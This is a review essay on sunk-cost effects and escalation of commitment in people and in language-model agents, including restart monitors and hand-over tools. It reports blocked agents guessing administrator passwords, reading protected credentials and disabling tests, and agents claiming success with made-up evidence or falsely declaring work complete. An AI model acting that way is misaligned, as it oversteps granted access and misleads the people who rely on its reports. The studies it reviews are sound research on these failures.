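**Reputation.** Observers tend to trust people who persist with a decision, but the evidence that this makes people persist is mixed. In the experiments with a partner, people persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions. In the much larger experiment by Dorison and colleagues, being observed made no difference.

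### When past spending should count

The textbook rule is to ignore sunk costs and compare only future costs and benefits. But past spending can be evidence about the future. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that depends on the hazard, meaning the chance that the next bit of investment will bring success if nothing has so far. Waiting for a bus illustrates three possibilities:

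- If buses come exactly every 20 minutes and someone has waited 15, they have at most 5 minutes left. The hazard has risen, so the time already spent is a good reason to stay.
- If they have waited 40 minutes for the same bus, something has probably gone wrong. The hazard has fallen, and the long wait is a reason to leave.
- If buses arrive entirely at random, one every 20 minutes on average, the expected wait is always 20 more minutes. Only in this case, where the hazard is constant, does the time already spent have no bearing on the decision.

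A manager may therefore be right to continue a project because a lot of money has already been spent on it, if that means it is nearly finished. But past spending can't justify ignoring bad news. It also doesn't explain Staw's original result, because the students who had made the first choice saw the same five years of figures as those who hadn't.

In a 2008 paper that the essay discusses, Felix Hoeffler argues that honouring sunk costs forfeits some immediate gains but helps people learn faster, because they can't discover what an option is worth if they keep abandoning it halfway. The essay adds the example of a computer program that is too optimistic about new projects and never finishes any because it always switches to whatever looks best. A person with the same optimism might do better if they were somewhat reluctant to quit.

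Continuing a failing project can benefit a person's reputation even when it loses their organisation money. Britain and France kept funding the supersonic airliner Concorde despite its poor commercial prospects, and the essay argues that continuing was in the politicians' and officials' own interest. Each may have reasoned well about their own position, at taxpayers' expense. Telling them about the sunk-cost fallacy would not have changed their incentives.

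Animal studies can separate the effect of past investment from the effect of what is still at stake. In a 1991 experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva, mother mice defended their litters against an intruder. Mothers with eight pups fought harder than mothers with four. The researchers removed four pups from some mothers that had nursed eight for eight days, and these mothers fought no harder than those that had only ever had four. How hard the mice fought depended on how many pups they still had, not on the effort they had already made.

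The same test for people is whether a newcomer with the same information and the same future would choose differently. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) came close to running it. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. None of the defences above covers this choice, since keeping the worse ticket didn't teach them anything or complete a project. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more because they own them, may be part of the reason, but it accounted for only about a third of the result. So some people do honour sunk costs against their own interests, but they were a minority here, and the 85% who would finish the radar-proof plane is a poor estimate of how common this is.

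## Failing plans and sunk costs in language-model agents

Like a manager whose project is failing, an agent that has worked on a task for hours may have to choose between putting more work into its plan and abandoning it. Agents are easier to test than managers because an experimenter can give an agent's notes to a fresh copy of the same model.

### When to start again

Suppose an agent is trying to fix a bug and has already spent 80,000 tokens. Finishing its current approach would cost another 40,000, with a 10% chance of success. Starting again with a different approach would cost 60,000, with a 50% chance. If the agent could repeat either option at the same odds until it succeeded, the expected cost of one success would be:

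continuing: 40,000 / 0.10 = 400,000 tokens

restarting: 60,000 / 0.50 = 120,000 tokens

Neither sum includes the 80,000 tokens the agent has already used. More realistically, the agent could continue once and restart if that failed, which would use an expected 40,000 + 0.9 × 120,000 = 148,000 tokens. Restarting immediately still uses fewer tokens, and continuing would use fewer only if the current approach had more than a one-in-three chance of working.

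Earlier work can still matter if it produced something useful. If the 80,000 tokens had produced sound code that only needed finishing, continuing might have a 50% chance of success and use an average of 80,000 tokens per success, which would make it the better choice. Continuing is also better if the agent has only 40,000 tokens left, because it can't complete a new attempt and a 10% chance of success is better than none. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that an agent with a fixed budget should restart only if a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed with the tokens that remain.

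The same arithmetic applies to programs that watch agents and restart the ones that seem to be failing. Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and a monitor flags 90% of those and, by mistake, 10% of the others. If a restarted attempt succeeds with probability r, restarting every flagged attempt changes the overall success rate by:

0.45 × r − 0.05 × (1 − r)

The success rate rises by 35 points with r = 0.8 but falls by 5 points with r = 0, because the monitor's only effect is then to interrupt attempts that would have worked. Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor that is 90% accurate, and conclude that we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a monitor helps.

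r is hard to estimate. Jain and Vedam ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 software issues. Restarting seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. Restarting lowered a second model's success rate by 42.29 points.

An agent that should restart may carry on for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The table shows how four of these reasons could apply to the agent in the example.

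| Cause | Why the agent continues | What a test should change |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending | Having spent 80,000 tokens makes it reluctant to abandon the approach | Only the amount already spent |
| Wrong diagnosis | It misunderstands the bug and thinks its approach has a 60% chance | What it knows about the bug |
| No permitted way to stop | It sees no acceptable ending except a finished fix | The ways it may end its work |
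| Repetition of earlier steps | Its context window is full of similar attempts, so another one is a likely continuation | The earlier steps in its context window |

Reluctance to abandon a plan is a sunk-cost effect only if it comes from the resources already used. The other three could make an agent waste the same tokens even if it ignored sunk costs.

### Staw's investment task, given to a model

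Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's case study for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The model made the first $10 million choice itself in 1,000 runs and inherited a predecessor's choice in another 1,000. As in Staw's study, it then saw the results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

After bad results, o4-mini gave an average of 4.65 million dollars to a division it had chosen itself and 5.18 million to one its predecessor had chosen. People in the same situation gave more to the division they had chosen themselves, both in Staw's original experiment and, by a smaller margin, in its replication. After good results, the model gave about 14 million dollars whoever had chosen the division. The results changed its allocation by 9 or 10 million dollars, compared with about half a million for who had made the choice.

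Responsibility may not have caused even that small difference. When the model had made the first choice, Barkett and colleagues also told it that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement, which could have made it more cautious about a failing division. The model also presumably chose the division it thought better, whereas the predecessor's choice was random. But a lasting preference can't explain the difference, because it would have made the model give more to its own division.

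A second study, Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), had a similar result. It tested seven models on decision problems from an existing benchmark, five of which concern escalation of commitment. In those five, the model reads about a past decision, sees evidence that it was wrong, and says how willing it is to change it (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024). One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. All seven models leaned toward being more willing to abandon a decision described as their own, the opposite of the human pattern, but with only five problems the result was not statistically reliable.

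These findings are a little surprising, because other experiments found that models give extra weight to answers labelled as their own. In those experiments, the model saw little besides its earlier answer and an objection, while here it also saw clear evidence that the decision had failed. Both investment studies varied who had made the earlier decision and kept its cost the same, so they test self-justification rather than sunk-cost effects.

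Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise a vice-president who had made the first investment and wanted its opinion of a plan for the second. After bad results, the model never supported putting more money into the failing division, but it supported moving the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of runs. After good results, it supported moving money away from the successful division in 85.8% of runs. This pattern is the opposite of what o4-mini did when it controlled the money, so the prompt or the scoring may not have measured what the researchers intended.

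### Two cases in which o4-mini escalated

Barkett and colleagues found far more escalation in another version of the task, in which two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a failed investment. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, the pair escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs. When the two were peers who had to decide jointly, they escalated in 99.2% of 251 runs.

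The results of the two arrangements differ greatly, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper lists the average share of the money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 with one copy in charge, 0.992 with peers and 0.487 overall. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would average about 0.73 overall. The first two numbers are identical to the escalation rates, so they are probably mislabelled, and it is hard to tell how much money the pairs put into the failing division.

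The experiment also didn't test pairs that faced a successful investment, or a single model given the same prompt alone. Two copies of one model may agree with whichever makes the first proposal. The 99.2% would then reflect the copies' tendency to agree, and they might have agreed on a rational first proposal just as easily.

In the other version, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was declining while its rival gained momentum. The vice-president's stock options depended on the declining division, and they also faced a divorce, a child's college fees, and threats to their job and reputation. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. In 97.45% of runs, it gave at least 60%.

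This character had a self-interested reason to fund the division, since someone whose savings depend on a division may benefit from propping it up even if the company loses money, like the officials who kept Concorde going. The prompt had the model weigh the trade-offs as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation, which nearly describes the expected behaviour. A model that played this character convincingly would produce the result even if it had no tendency of its own to escalate.

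There was also no control group. Barkett and colleagues compared the 69% with an even split, but to know which detail mattered, they would need to test the same character without the stock options or without the two decades of support. The 2,000 runs are less informative than they seem. The median allocation equalled the lower quartile, at 64.61%, and the upper quartile equalled the maximum, at 83.60%, so the model must have repeated the same few answers many times.

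Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, o4-mini. Their results indicate that it mostly follows the figures when it decides alone, but that giving it a character under enough pressure can make it do otherwise.

### Experiments that change only the past

To isolate the effect of past spending, an experimenter has to vary that spending while keeping future prospects the same. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, came close to this by giving OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business decisions with and without a sentence about an earlier investment. There were 12 conditions, some of which used invented projects or told the model that the experiment was about sunk costs. The sentence about the investment made no difference in nine conditions and changed the share of decisions to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Bose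 puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

But the problems may have been too easy, because their wording made it explicit that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Differences of exactly zero suggest that the model gave the same answer nearly every time, which leaves no room for a sunk cost to change it. A fairer test would use a close decision, like the one facing the agent in the example, which had a one-in-three chance of finishing its bug fix. Bose tested sunk costs on only one model, but cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible effects in eight models.

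Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran the closest experiment on agents that search for information. They invented small collections of documents and asked questions such as which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. One chain of four documents led to the answer, and another chain led nowhere. Before an agent began, the researchers wrote ten search steps along the dead end into its history, as if it had taken them. Comparison runs began with ten steps of nearly the same length through irrelevant documents, or with no earlier steps. The agent had 12 tool calls left in every run.

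Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having changed direction if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route. Every model did so every time when it had no earlier steps. The table shows how often each model changed direction after the two kinds of history. The last column, from a separate comparison, shows how much that rate changed when the researchers described the dead-end work as a previous assistant's instead of the agent's own.

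| Model | After irrelevant steps | After dead-end steps | Change when the work was someone else's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
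| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | −8.0 |

Dead-end steps made eight of the nine models less likely to change direction. The effect was small in most of them, but Qwen3-Next usually stayed on the dead end, and two dead-end steps caused most of the drop. The length of the history can't explain this, because the irrelevant steps were about as long.

Past effort may not explain this result, which Xiao and Yu call a sunk-cost effect. The dead-end steps also contain leads, such as people and organisations that the agent can look up next, while the irrelevant steps mention nothing on either route. The researchers also told the agent to continue from where it had left off. An agent unaffected by past effort might still follow the most recent lead, either because it treated the lead as credible or because another search of the same kind was the most likely continuation.

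The newcomer test, in the last column of the table, favours this reading. If agents were reluctant to waste their own work, they should have changed direction more often when the work belonged to someone else. None of the differences was statistically reliable, and the largest, in Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction to this prediction. The agents apparently stayed on the dead end because of the content of the notes, regardless of who had written them. People also persist because of what others have invested, so the result doesn't exclude every kind of sunk-cost effect.

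*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tests models on a game adapted from psychologists' research on sunk costs, in which players collect sea creatures to fill fishing nets. It calculates how much more valuable abandoning a goal must be than persisting before a player is equally likely to do either. For an ideal player the difference is zero, and a player who needs a larger one persists too long. Overall, the paper finds that models used in the ordinary way seldom choose goals as people do. Persisting too long in this game would not necessarily show a sunk-cost effect, because a model might be estimating the values badly or simply repeating its last move.

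Even when an agent is not reluctant to quit, retrying could do harm if the failed attempts in its context window make the next attempt worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this effect mathematically. For illustration, if a task takes ten tool calls and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent gets through all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If an earlier failure raises the chance of an error to 10% per call, the probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The paper assumes that failures have this effect and does not measure it. In a small test by Jain and Vedam, discarding an agent's conversation but keeping its files did not raise its success rate.

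None of these experiments interrupts an agent partway through a task and varies only the number of tokens it has already used. An experiment that did so would give the agent the same notes, remaining tokens and odds of success in every case, but tell it that it had used either 8,000 or 80,000 tokens so far. The agent would then choose between continuing and restarting when the two were almost equally good. The prompt would have to state the odds because high token use is also evidence that a task is hard, which is a sensible reason to stop.

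### Repairing the wrong problem

Observing agents on realistic tasks shows where their effort goes, but makes it harder to separate the causes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 attempts at 89 command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each running in three different agent programs. Of these attempts, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked every label against the full record.

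In a typical failed run, the agent made the decisive mistake at step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16, and the run continued to step 27. In 57.9% of cases, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread information it already had. One agent tried to create a directory and then a user group with a single command. It received an error message saying that "sudo", a program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory, and it built everything in the wrong place. But the error came from the second half of the command, which runs only if the first half succeeds, so the agent had already created the directory.

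Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after the point of no return. They counted every step after that point as wasted.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
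| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem detected a failure but misdiagnosed its cause, then tried one plausible fix after another. They wasted the most steps, and sunk costs aren't needed to explain why. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success will calculate that it needs about 67,000 tokens per success (40,000 / 0.6) and reasonably continue. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a wrong estimate. Warning this agent about sunk costs would not help, because it needs a better diagnosis.

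The study is observational, so it can't establish causes. The annotators read the records to distinguish a wrong diagnosis from mere repetition, but an agent that repeats itself may also have a wrong diagnosis. "Wasted" is also a judgement in hindsight, because a run counts as beyond recovery if the agent never recovered, which it couldn't have known at the time. Even another model that read the transcripts step by step and knew what each task required recognised only 28.8% of the runs that were already lost.

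Making mistakes did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of successful runs also made at least one error and recovered from it. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal, while only 37% of failed runs did so before they became unrecoverable. This comparison favours the successful runs, which had until the end to respond. A failed run typically had one step between its decisive mistake and the point of no return, and the first visible sign of the mistake often came after that.

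*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), which compares ways to help stalled coding agents, also suggests that stuck agents need information. On single-function problems, a thousand tokens of added information improved results from four to more than twenty times as much as a thousand tokens of further computation. Because the researchers chose what each agent received, this comes close to isolating the value of a better diagnosis.

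### An option to hand over the work

Sometimes an agent can't remove an obstacle even if it diagnoses it correctly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 software repairs that agents could in principle complete and added faults to the computing environment. In six of the twelve conditions, the agent needed outside help to make progress again. For example, the folder with the bug might belong to the system administrator, so the agent could read the code but not change it.

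For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would be enough to show that the agent was blocked. For the locked folder, the agent had to have had an edit refused and to have either checked who owned the files or tried and failed to change the permissions. A single error wasn't enough, because two other faults disappeared if the agent tried again. These definitions provide a standard for how long an agent should persist, which many observations of failing agents lack.

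Eight models attempted the repairs with a limit of 80 steps, once with the ordinary tools and once with an added tool for handing the problem to a person. The table covers the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the repair required outside help and the agent gathered enough evidence of this both times.

| | Ordinary tools | With the hand-over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
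| Further tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Continued until a limit stopped the run | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling the tests that the repair had to pass. Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests most often, in 18.0% of its blocked runs with the ordinary tools.

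Agents in both versions had done the same amount of work when the evidence became sufficient, so that work can't explain the difference between the columns. A sunk-cost effect may still exist, but if so, a new tool and a few instructions overcame much of it.

The experiment doesn't quite show that agents persist because they have no permitted way to stop. Agents could already use the ordinary tools to end their work, mark the repair as unverified and explain why. The new tool came with instructions that made handing over an acceptable outcome, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the two separately. They suspect that agents persist because companies reward them in training for finishing tasks, but they didn't vary the training.

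The results also differed between models. With the ordinary tools, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often reached the step limit, and adding the hand-over tool cut the share of such runs by 73 and 65 percentage points, respectively. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, with or without the hand-over tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely reached it, but usually ended by declaring its work complete and unverified, and used the hand-over tool in only 19.7% of blocked runs.

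For this last model, the researchers added a program that watched for patterns of evidence, such as a refused edit followed by a failed attempt to change the permissions, and reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, the agent handed over 42.5% of blocked runs with the reminder and 16.3% without it. When the agent handed over a run, the researchers removed the obstacle and let it continue. The agent eventually solved 21.8% of blocked tasks with the reminder, compared with 7.6% without it. On tasks without a fault, the reminder made no reliable difference.

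Agents with the hand-over tool can give up too early when the obstacle is temporary. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. The hand-over tickets nearly always named the obstacle and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% described its progress incompletely, which would leave the next person to work out what it had already fixed.

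### Stopping early and reporting success

In the longest tasks researchers have studied, persistence with a failing plan is seldom the problem. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine recent models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on one another. For example, an agent might write an interpreter for one version of a programming language, then upgrade its own code through four later versions. Agents had two to four hours for each request. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every request in a project in only 18.5% of its attempts.

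Agents rarely failed because time ran out. Only 12% of failed requests ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed request used 24% to 37% of the available time and left more than an hour unused. Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of the agents' final reports. After 52% of failed requests, the agent declared the work complete and named no shortcoming. After another 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents gave the time limit as a reason in only 3% of the reports.

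An agent's claim to have finished is therefore weak evidence that it has. When agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming, their work still failed hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. These reports were wrong 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% of the time for Grok 4.7.

These agents seem to do the opposite of those Chen and colleagues studied, which kept trying long after they should have stopped. Feedback may explain the difference. A locked folder produces an error at every attempt, so the agent always has something left to repair. In the long projects, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished never has to choose between continuing and restarting, so the work it has already done can't influence that choice.

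Tests that an agent writes reflect its own misunderstandings. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Other agents dismissed the evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid result where the documentation called for a zero, accepted it because the code from the previous stage did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. It kept to the inherited work, but this resembles a wrong diagnosis more than a reluctance to waste effort, since correcting the error would have taken little of the remaining time.

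The agents that passed the same requests had usually compared their work with something they hadn't written. On a network security protocol task, a successful run by Claude Opus 5.5 built an established test program from the local package registry and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon had tested its work against only one existing implementation. Passing and failing sessions on the same request lasted about equally long, so working longer doesn't explain why some agents succeeded.

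## Whether models inherit these habits from human text

Language models learn to write from human text, so they may also have learned from it to defend their claims. *CogBias* (2026), a study of psychological biases in models, assumes that human writing is full of such biases and that models learn from it. It attributes a separate group of biases to the training process, including training on human ratings.

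The source of a habit affects how a developer could remove it. Developers can change post-training fairly easily, but changing the pretraining text may mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Four possible routes

The most obvious way for models to inherit these habits is by imitating how people argue. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a model trained to predict words tends to reproduce the most common patterns in its training data. In a dispute, the model may therefore refuse to back down.

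Models have also learned from the psychology literature and may imitate the behavior it describes. This could explain why free choice affected GPT-4o's opinion of Putin in the way textbooks describe.

Post-training is another possible source of these habits, even if its examples contain no stubbornness. An assistant that learns to treat the conversation so far as reliable will also rely on its own earlier mistakes.

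Finally, earlier text may simply make similar text more likely, whoever wrote it.

All four could operate at once, but each predicts something different on its own.

| Route | In a model with pretraining only | Resemblance to people | What should weaken the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating how people argue | Habit already present | Models err in the same direction as people | Pretraining on text in which people concede more often |
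| Knowing the psychology literature | Present if the model recognises the experiment | Models match published findings, even ones that later failed to replicate | Disguising the experiment |
| Post-training examples and rewards | Weak or absent | None in particular | Different examples or rewards |
| Effect of earlier text on later text | Already present | None in particular | Removing the earlier text, whoever wrote it |

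### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of pretraining from that of post-training. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collection of example instructions and replies associated with each. T5's collection, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. OLMo's, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers trained each model on each collection three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.

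They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each test has a control version and a treatment version of the same question. In one, the model plays a quality manager who must decide how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The control version just asks for the percentage. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If a model chooses 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version, then:

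bias score = (treatment − control) / larger of the two = (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33

The sign is reversed for biases that are expected to lower the answer, so a positive score always means the model moved in the same direction people do. A score near zero means the extra wording made no systematic difference. Itzhak and colleagues treat anything between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

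Each model therefore had a profile of 32 scores. When the researchers grouped models by pretraining, the average distance between profiles was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between groups. When they grouped the same models by instruction data, it was 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between groups. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data only adjusts them.

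The separation is modest, though. On a common measure where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03 and at random 0.01.

Only a few of the 32 biases involve defending an earlier claim or plan. The table shows the average scores for three of these and, for comparison, for the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a gain or a loss.

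| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for one's existing belief) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Conservatism (changing a belief too little after new evidence) | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The framing effect fits the paper's conclusion, since its scores depend on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the instruction data. But the average scores for escalation and confirmation bias were all within the neutral range, so the researchers had no bias to trace. Conservatism, the closest of the 32 biases to belief perseverance, was outside that range in OLMo trained on Flan but not in OLMo trained on Tulu-2 or any other model, so the instruction data may have mattered more for this bias. This result is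 uncertain, because the three runs scored 0.05, 0.14 and 0.25.

The experiment may also understate the effect of instruction data. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues used a less intensive training method and 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, which its developers trained in full, scored 0.44 on framing and 0.90 on favouring one's own group, while the researchers' version scored 0.11 and 0.19. More thorough post-training might therefore move a model much further from its pretrained profile.

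A bias linked to pretraining does not necessarily come from human habits. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their training text. Both were trained largely on human writing, yet the believability of a conclusion biased the original versions' judgments of valid arguments in opposite directions, with scores of −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. If both had simply inherited the human bias, both scores would be positive.

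The models are small and old by current standards. The tests are written management scenarios with a fixed list of answers, and none of the tests requires a model to defend something it said earlier in a conversation.

### Before and after post-training

In 2024 the same researchers, with Nir Rosenfeld, reported that instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, usually raises bias scores. The newer paper has similar evidence. On three measures, OLMo and T5 scored between −0.03 and 0.09 after pretraining alone, but between −0.32 and 0.53 after their developers tuned them. Itzhak and colleagues reconcile this with their conclusion by supposing that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning brings out.

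A bias score near zero is hard to interpret in a pretrained model, however, because the model may not understand the questions, and a model that answers at random shows no bias on any test. Before tuning, OLMo answered 28.6% of the MMLU exam questions correctly and T5 answered 23.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

A more recent comparison avoids part of this problem by counting only questions that a model can answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the pretrained and tuned versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue. One cue was a made-up earlier reply in which the model appeared to choose a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from the correct answer to the planted one. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

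| Model | Pretraining only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3% | 66.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.6% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.7% | 27.7% |

If the effect arose only because later text tends to agree with earlier text, pretrained models should show it at least as strongly as tuned ones. Four of the five pretrained models hardly showed it, which suggests that post-training causes it. But pretrained models have been trained on little or no text with the labels that mark who is speaking in a chat, so they may not have treated the planted reply as an answer to the question. They also gave far fewer usable answers. Mistral's figure is based on 215 questions before tuning and 2,185 after it.

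Qwen shows the reverse pattern. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter some of its pretraining data and to write part of it. Gupta and colleagues think this may have contributed to the pattern, although they couldn't test it. Pretraining data can therefore include text written by models, so a habit a model has after pretraining may have come from another model.

OLMo-2's developers also released versions from intermediate stages of post-training, which show when the change occurred. Across the misleading cues, the share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first stage, when the model learns from example replies and hasn't yet been trained on which replies people prefer. So in this model, at least, most of the change came from the example replies rather than from human ratings.

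Gupta and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity differed between yielding to a planted earlier answer and yielding to a user's suggestion. In Llama, the two patterns pointed in partly opposite directions. A model's consistency with itself and its deference to users may therefore need separate explanations. In a related result on moral dilemmas, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that none of eight models committed more often to a position attributed to the user than to one attributed to the model itself.

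Post-training can also create a bias that people don't have. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that chatbots tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite. Human participants did not show this tendency. The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The chatbot version had the bias, but the pretrained version and a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

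The pretrained model still matters, because the same examples can affect different models differently. When Wu and colleagues trained models on "unlovable" instead of "lovable" reactions, Llama became 27 to 37 percentage points more likely to change its answers after pushback, but the rates for Qwen3 and Gemma barely changed.

Searching the training data is unlikely to show whether a model inherited a habit from human text. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that a biased answer can occasionally be traced to one training example. For most biased prompts, no single example stood out, and the cause was more likely spread across many.

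### Where models and people differ

In some studies, models make different mistakes from people, which is evidence against the idea that they copy the way people defend their claims. Models have tended to be more willing to abandon a failing decision when it was their own, and they often give too much weight to disagreement, whereas people tend to find fault with evidence against their views.

Kraishan tested seven newer models on the benchmark Itzhak and colleagues used and found only one of six biases, anchoring, clearly in the human direction. Confirmation bias leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but the result, based on five problems, wasn't statistically reliable. The framing effect was reliably reversed, with an average score of −0.34, whereas all four of the OLMo and T5 averages were positive. Kraishan's formula is slightly different, so only the signs of the scores are directly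 comparable. Kraishan hypothesizes that training models to give "rational" answers may have overcorrected their biases.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested a more specific prediction from human psychology. Petrocelli and colleagues (2007) had found that people who express an attitude repeatedly become harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues gave six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, followed by up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one version of the experiment, the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 each time they answered. If models behaved like people, these repeated ratings should have made them harder to persuade.

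Adding confidence ratings made the models less resistant to the messages in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B's fell in every condition, by 6 to 25 points. In one of the largest changes, Qwen 2.5-7B kept a correct answer despite the messages on 61.1% of the hate-speech questions without confidence ratings, but on 4.9% with them.

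Twelve out of 18 is not strong evidence by itself, since a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time. But most of the exceptions came from Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, the two models that were easiest to persuade without ratings. Llama 3.2-3B had resisted on less than 5% of questions in every subject, so its resistance could hardly fall. Mistral's resistance on factual questions rose 36 points from 8.9%, so the effect isn't universal.

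The comparison with people is also loose, because the study had no human participants and rating one's confidence in a fact is not the same as repeating an opinion. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence rating may amplify doubts that would otherwise stay hidden, or that the extra task may interfere with keeping the answer. They also suggest that a model's stated confidence is only weakly connected to whatever keeps its answer stable.

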